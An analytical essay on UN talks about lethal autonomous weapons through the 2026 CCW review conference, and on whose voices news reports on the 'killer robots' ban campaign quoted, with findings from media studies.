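On 24 November, the states finally approved only more talks. Under the mandate, the GGE would meet for ten days in 2018, half of what the campaign had wanted, to discuss the characteristics of the weapons, the human role in using them and "possible options" for dealing with them. The group was not instructed to negotiate. Most states were unhappy with the draft report's lack of ambition, and the chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, said that from a national perspective he shared their disappointment.

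Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, also reported that most states at the session saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Wareham drew on Acheson's notes. The majority also depends heavily on how one counts the members of the Non-Aligned Movement, for whom Venezuela delivered a single statement. A bloc's statement is decent evidence of a general preference for new law, but it doesn't show that each member would push for a ban if doing so meant a quarrel with the United States or Russia.

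### From "possible measures" to "an instrument"

The wording of the mandates is the easiest way to follow the next nine years of diplomacy. In December 2021 the treaty's members told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later they gave it the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or something much weaker, and the last phrase kept both possibilities open.

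The 2023 mandate was also the first to run for three years, according to the Dutch government site Netherlands and You. The group's Dutch chair used the time to develop a "rolling text", a draft he revised between sessions. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The version of this statement submitted to the treaty's annual meeting that November, a working paper published by the United Nations (2025), lists 44 names. They include France and Germany, which had called a ban premature in 2017 but were now ready to negotiate, though not necessarily on a complete ban. The US, Russia, Israel and China are not on the list.

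Support continued to grow. In 2025 the General Assembly asked the treaty's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", in a resolution that 156 states backed, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The Assembly votes by majority, so no single state could block the resolution. By September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the GGE's text, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring project.

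The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The chair described this as the end of three intensive years. Advocates of a treaty thought Russia and the US had weakened the report.

### The review conference of November 2026

Members of the treaty hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh ran in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states open negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them.

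Russia held up the opening on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that Moscow objected to the European Union's right to speak. He added that many delegations had come to see the EU as hypocritical for saying much more about Ukraine than about Gaza. The conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, and worked in informal meetings.

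Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal's wording changed over the week. It began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the drafters tried a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

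On Friday, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that states could not leave "with empty hands", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", though it no longer promised a treaty. By half past three, both phrases were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and left its legal status open.

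Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the headline of his article blames both Russia and the US. The evidence against Russia is stronger. In describing the last hours, Løvold attributes the final deletions to Russia alone. Rauf also says that "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence, and Reuters wrote that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome. The US certainly opposed binding rules, but the claim that it helped weaken particular phrases during the week rests mainly on Løvold and other campaigners.

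Official documents can't be used to establish who objected to what, because a consensus text contains only the words that everyone accepted, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. They do show progress, though it was very slow. The formula in 2021 was already "elaborate, by consensus", and five years later the states were still using it, but what they were to elaborate had changed from "possible measures" to "an instrument".

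The conference's Swiss chair and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the deal a significant achievement. Nakamitsu conceded that one could also take a negative view of it, since Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement that year. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare a separate process outside the treaty. One precedent is the Oslo Process, in which a group of governments negotiated the ban on cluster munitions without waiting for consensus in Geneva. Rauf thought a similar move on autonomous weapons would depend on how the talks of 2027 and 2028 go, and on whether the majority has the will to leave. If those states left, they could write a strict treaty without Russian or American consent, but they could not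 make either country join. They would have to hope, as Bengio did in 2018, that stigma would influence the armies that worry them most.

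## How scientists, governments and soldiers were represented

Each of Sample's three reports covered an action by supporters of a ban, so scientists were bound to feature in them. Whether governments and soldiers should have featured too depends on the purpose of a news report about an appeal.

### Two standards of fairness

On a narrow standard, the appeal is the news, so when a hundred researchers write to a prime minister, the reporter should tell readers who they are, what they want and why, and then give the government's position in a sentence or two. There are decent reasons for stopping there. News reports are short, governments can publicise their views whenever they like, and matching every signatory with an opponent can mislead readers by suggesting that a profession is evenly split when it isn't.

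A broader standard would choose sources according to the subject. Whether to ban a weapon is a question of military policy, and someone who can build face-recognition software doesn't necessarily know how an army would use it, what the law already forbids or how a rival state would respond. By this standard, a report on the appeal would also need to quote a soldier, a military analyst or a lawyer. In February 2018, at the end of his exchange with Russell and his colleagues, Scharre asked for a "cross-disciplinary dialogue" in a passage that CNAS published. He wanted ethicists, lawyers, human rights advocates, military professionals and political scientists to join the people who build robots and AI. He was talking about the debate as a whole, but his reason, that the issue touches so many disciplines, also applies to newspapers' choice of sources.

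Diplomats had already organised the first GGE session on similar lines. Wareham records separate panels on technology, on military effects, and on law and ethics, with six experts on each of the first two. Covering these subjects separately is much easier over a week in Geneva than in one article.

The choice between the standards is less stark if a reporter considers the scientists' claims separately. An AI researcher is the right person to ask whether a small drone could pick out a face. But the prediction that such drones would reach warlords through the black market is about armies and smugglers, so a reporter who repeats it solely on the researcher's authority gives it too much weight. Adding one paragraph from a military analyst would fix that without giving opponents equal space.

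Such people were easy to find. The campaign's own list of coverage includes four articles by Scharre between 9 and 14 November 2017, two for Just Security and one each for CNN and Defense One. Fox Business carried an item by Ralph Peters, a retired lieutenant colonel, and Amandeep Singh Gill, who chaired the talks, wrote for The Hindu on the day they opened. Even the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2018 pledge, included Scharre among the guests on *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, a podcast about why so many AI researchers were worried.

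### The campaign's calendar

Wareham says press interest in the 2017 talks began "in earnest" on 6 November, when the researchers' letters to the Australian and Canadian prime ministers were released. She calls *Slaughterbots* "central" to the coverage over the two weeks of meetings. Sample's two November reports fall on the dates of those events. The letters were dated 2 November and his article appeared the day they became public, so he may have seen them in advance, as organisations often give reporters documents early on condition that they hold the story. He could also have written the article in an afternoon.

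The film gave journalists something to describe, while a government that thought it was too early to legislate had no comparable images to offer. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, an academic book from 2025, argues that fully autonomous weapons are still largely conceptual, and that imagination fills the gaps in what people know about them. Imagined weapons then become a way to carry expert knowledge into journalism and policy making.

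The campaign later taught its members how to work with the press. *Campaigners Kit* (Hunt, 2020) has a chapter on the basics of media work and another on social media, together about twenty of its eighty-odd pages. Hunt wrote the first version in March 2019, after all three of Sample's reports, so it is not evidence of how anyone approached him. Ministries and arms companies also employ press officers to court reporters, so there is nothing sinister in a campaign doing the same.

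We can't tell from the dates whether Sample rang the Ministry of Defence, whether anyone there answered, or whether an editor cut the reply. An AFP story of 10 November, timed to the same talks, quoted both Wareham and Gill, a serving ambassador. Wareham welcomed it as a "helpful" lead-in, so a story could suit the campaign's calendar and still include an official.

All three of Sample's headlines use the phrase "killer robots", which reveals no more about his sources. It is the campaign's phrase, but its opponents also used it, including Kambhampati in the Guardian and Tom Callender in a Daily Signal article of 27 November that called the effort to ban the weapons misguided. Bode and Huelss cite Sample's 2018 report in an academic paper on autonomous weapons as an example of the popular term, but they don't discuss whom he quoted.

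### What the media studies counted

Several groups of researchers have measured press coverage of AI, and one group names Sample in its results. That group analysed 3,098 articles on AI that appeared in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021. Software sorted the articles by vocabulary into 14 clusters, and the researchers treated each cluster as a frame, or a way of presenting what an issue is about. One frame was AI weapons. Two people checked 210 randomly chosen articles and agreed with the software about the frame 90 per cent of the time.

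The researchers cite Sample and his colleague Alex Hern as examples of the few Guardian writers with more than twenty articles on AI. They also scored the tone of articles, with higher numbers for more positive ones. The Guardian averaged −0.02, between the New York Times at −0.15 and Gizmodo at 0.32, but articles within each outlet varied far more than the averages did. The Guardian's score covers everything it published on AI, including health care and games, and does not show who was quoted in three articles on weapons.

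In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Only 480 of those, about 0.4 per cent, used what the researchers called the "Killer Robots" frame. The frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, during heavy campaigning, and they suggest that *Slaughterbots* may explain a smaller rise in 2017.

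In the articles the study covered, US government bodies made up 25 per cent of the organisations mentioned, AI companies 31.5 per cent and non-governmental organisations only 4.6 per cent. These figures don't show whether the coverage favoured governments, because an article in which a campaigner attacks the Pentagon counts as a mention of the Pentagon. The study has no figure for the Guardian, and its search terms, which included "laws of war" and the number of the Pentagon's directive, would catch articles by people on any side.

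Imbrie and colleagues illustrate the frame with a CNN report in which a soldier raises the alarm. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, warned against unleashing robots "that we don't know how to control". He wanted to keep the ethical rules of war in place, which is not the same as wanting a treaty, but he was not arguing for the weapons either.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) compares whose views newspapers reported with whom they mentioned. It covers 1,588 articles from eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, published between November 2020 and November 2022. Eleven trained coders recorded who put forward each view of AI, and software counted the people and organisations that appeared as the subject of a sentence. Politicians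 made up 3.2 per cent of the voices in the human count and 32.8 per cent in the automated one. Journalists usually seem to have written about politicians without reporting their arguments.

Journalists supplied 62.6 per cent of the views in the human count, business people 13.4 per cent and scientists 11.5 per cent. Soldiers and judges, whom the researchers grouped together, had a marginal share. The Guardian was one of the eight newspapers, but Zai and colleagues give only combined results, and their study period starts more than two years after Sample's last report on the subject.

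A closer benchmark for Britain in 2018 is *An Industry-Led Debate*, in which Brennen and Nielsen studied eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) reported that a third of articles were based on industry sources, nearly twice as many as on academic ones and six times as many as on government ones. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* says instead that a third of the individual sources were from industry. This version is probably correct, because the Reuters Institute published the research.

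On that reading, government supplied roughly one source in eighteen. British reporters seldom turned to officials in AI stories, so an article on autonomous weapons without one would have been normal for the time. That is a weak defence of such an article, because much of the AI coverage was about new products, including running shoes, and a defence ministry has far more to add to a story about weapons.

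Brennen and Nielsen also found that left-leaning outlets stressed ethics and discrimination, while right-leaning ones stressed economics and geopolitics. If that pattern held for weapons, a left-leaning newspaper such as the Guardian would be more likely to present a ban as a moral question than as a strategic one. But this is a tendency across outlets, and a science editor covering a letter from scientists might not follow it.

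*The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and its media problems* (Tschersich, 2018), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, is the only study that examined coverage of the campaign specifically. Tschersich coded 111 articles from 17 newspapers and tabloids for how the campaign created knowledge and spread its message. He concluded that the message was "sticky" but that the campaign lacked representation in the big newspapers and was ambiguous, even paradoxical, about whether killer robots already existed.

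That last finding seems at odds with the hundreds of articles in Wareham's list, though her list includes small websites and many versions of the same story. Tschersich regarded the threat from these weapons as inevitable and the campaign's success as a public good, so he may have expected more coverage than a neutral observer would. Even so, his result counts against the idea that large newspapers in general acted as the campaign's mouthpiece. His abstract doesn't single out the Guardian or Sample.

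### A BBC report, person by person

A single article can show what these large studies miss. BBC News' *Call to ban killer robots in wars* covered a similar appeal by scientists at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Washington in February 2019. It quotes three people, who can be sorted by occupation.

| Group | People quoted | Words in direct quotation |
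|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Ryan Gariepy, Clearpath Robotics | about 85 |
| Campaigners | Mary Wareham, Human Rights Watch | about 70 |
| Academic researchers | Peter Asaro, the New School | about 50 |
| Government officials | none | 0 |
| Soldiers | none | 0 |

The table makes the article look more varied than it was, because all three people were on the same side. Gariepy had been the first to sign the 2017 letter from company founders, and Asaro was on the campaign's delegation in Geneva that November, according to Wareham. The BBC introduced Asaro only by his university, so a reader, or a coder relying on the article alone, would have taken him for an independent academic.

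The report also falls short of the narrow standard, because it doesn't include even a sentence on any government's position. It mentions that the campaign wants an international treaty but not that several powerful states opposed one.

A lawyer or a soldier would have added something to the reporting. Asaro suggested that the people who made an autonomous weapon might be responsible for an unlawful killing. That point of law is disputed, and a manufacturer's lawyer would have had a ready answer. Gariepy objected that developers and scientists far from the battlefield would in effect be deciding whom to kill, with "no conception of the situation" there. This is a good argument against the weapons, and also a reason to ask someone who has been on a battlefield.

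The BBC report shows only that a major British news organisation could cover such an appeal without an opposing voice. It is not a measure of Sample's work, because it had a different author, came out seven months after the last of his three reports and concerned a different event.

### What a source count would need to record

To settle the matter for Sample, a coder would have to list everyone in his three articles. Because of the gap that Zai and colleagues found, the coder would first record whether each person is quoted directly, paraphrased or merely named, and then record where the words came from. A reporter can copy a sentence from an open letter with little effort, while an answer in an interview may show that he pressed the person on a weak point.

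Coders should be able to record more than one occupation for each person quoted. Scharre had served as an army ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, and had worked on policy at the Pentagon before he became a think-tank analyst. If an article quoted only him, different coders could count him as a soldier, a former official or an analyst. Ties to the campaign, the arms industry and governments should go in a separate column, and the coder would have to look them up, as Asaro's case shows.

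Another column should record each person's view of a ban, including support for strict rules without prohibition. A separate column should record the kind of claim they make, since an engineer is better qualified to comment on image recognition than to predict an arms race. The count should also include governments that appear without a spokesperson, because a line such as "the ministry declined to comment" shows that the reporter asked, even though it doesn't give the government's view.

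The fairest comparison for the results would be other newspapers' reports of the same event, written under the same deadline. Wareham's list includes Newsweek and Ottawa Citizen coverage of the letters on 7 November 2017, and articles on the scientists' warnings in the Daily Mail, the Independent and the Telegraph on 13 and 14 November. Two people should code all the articles independently and report how often they agree.

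Even a careful count would cover only three articles by Sample, with perhaps a handful of people in each, so percentages would be almost meaningless. For example, if the BBC had quoted one general in its report, the share of soldiers among the people quoted would have risen from zero to a quarter.
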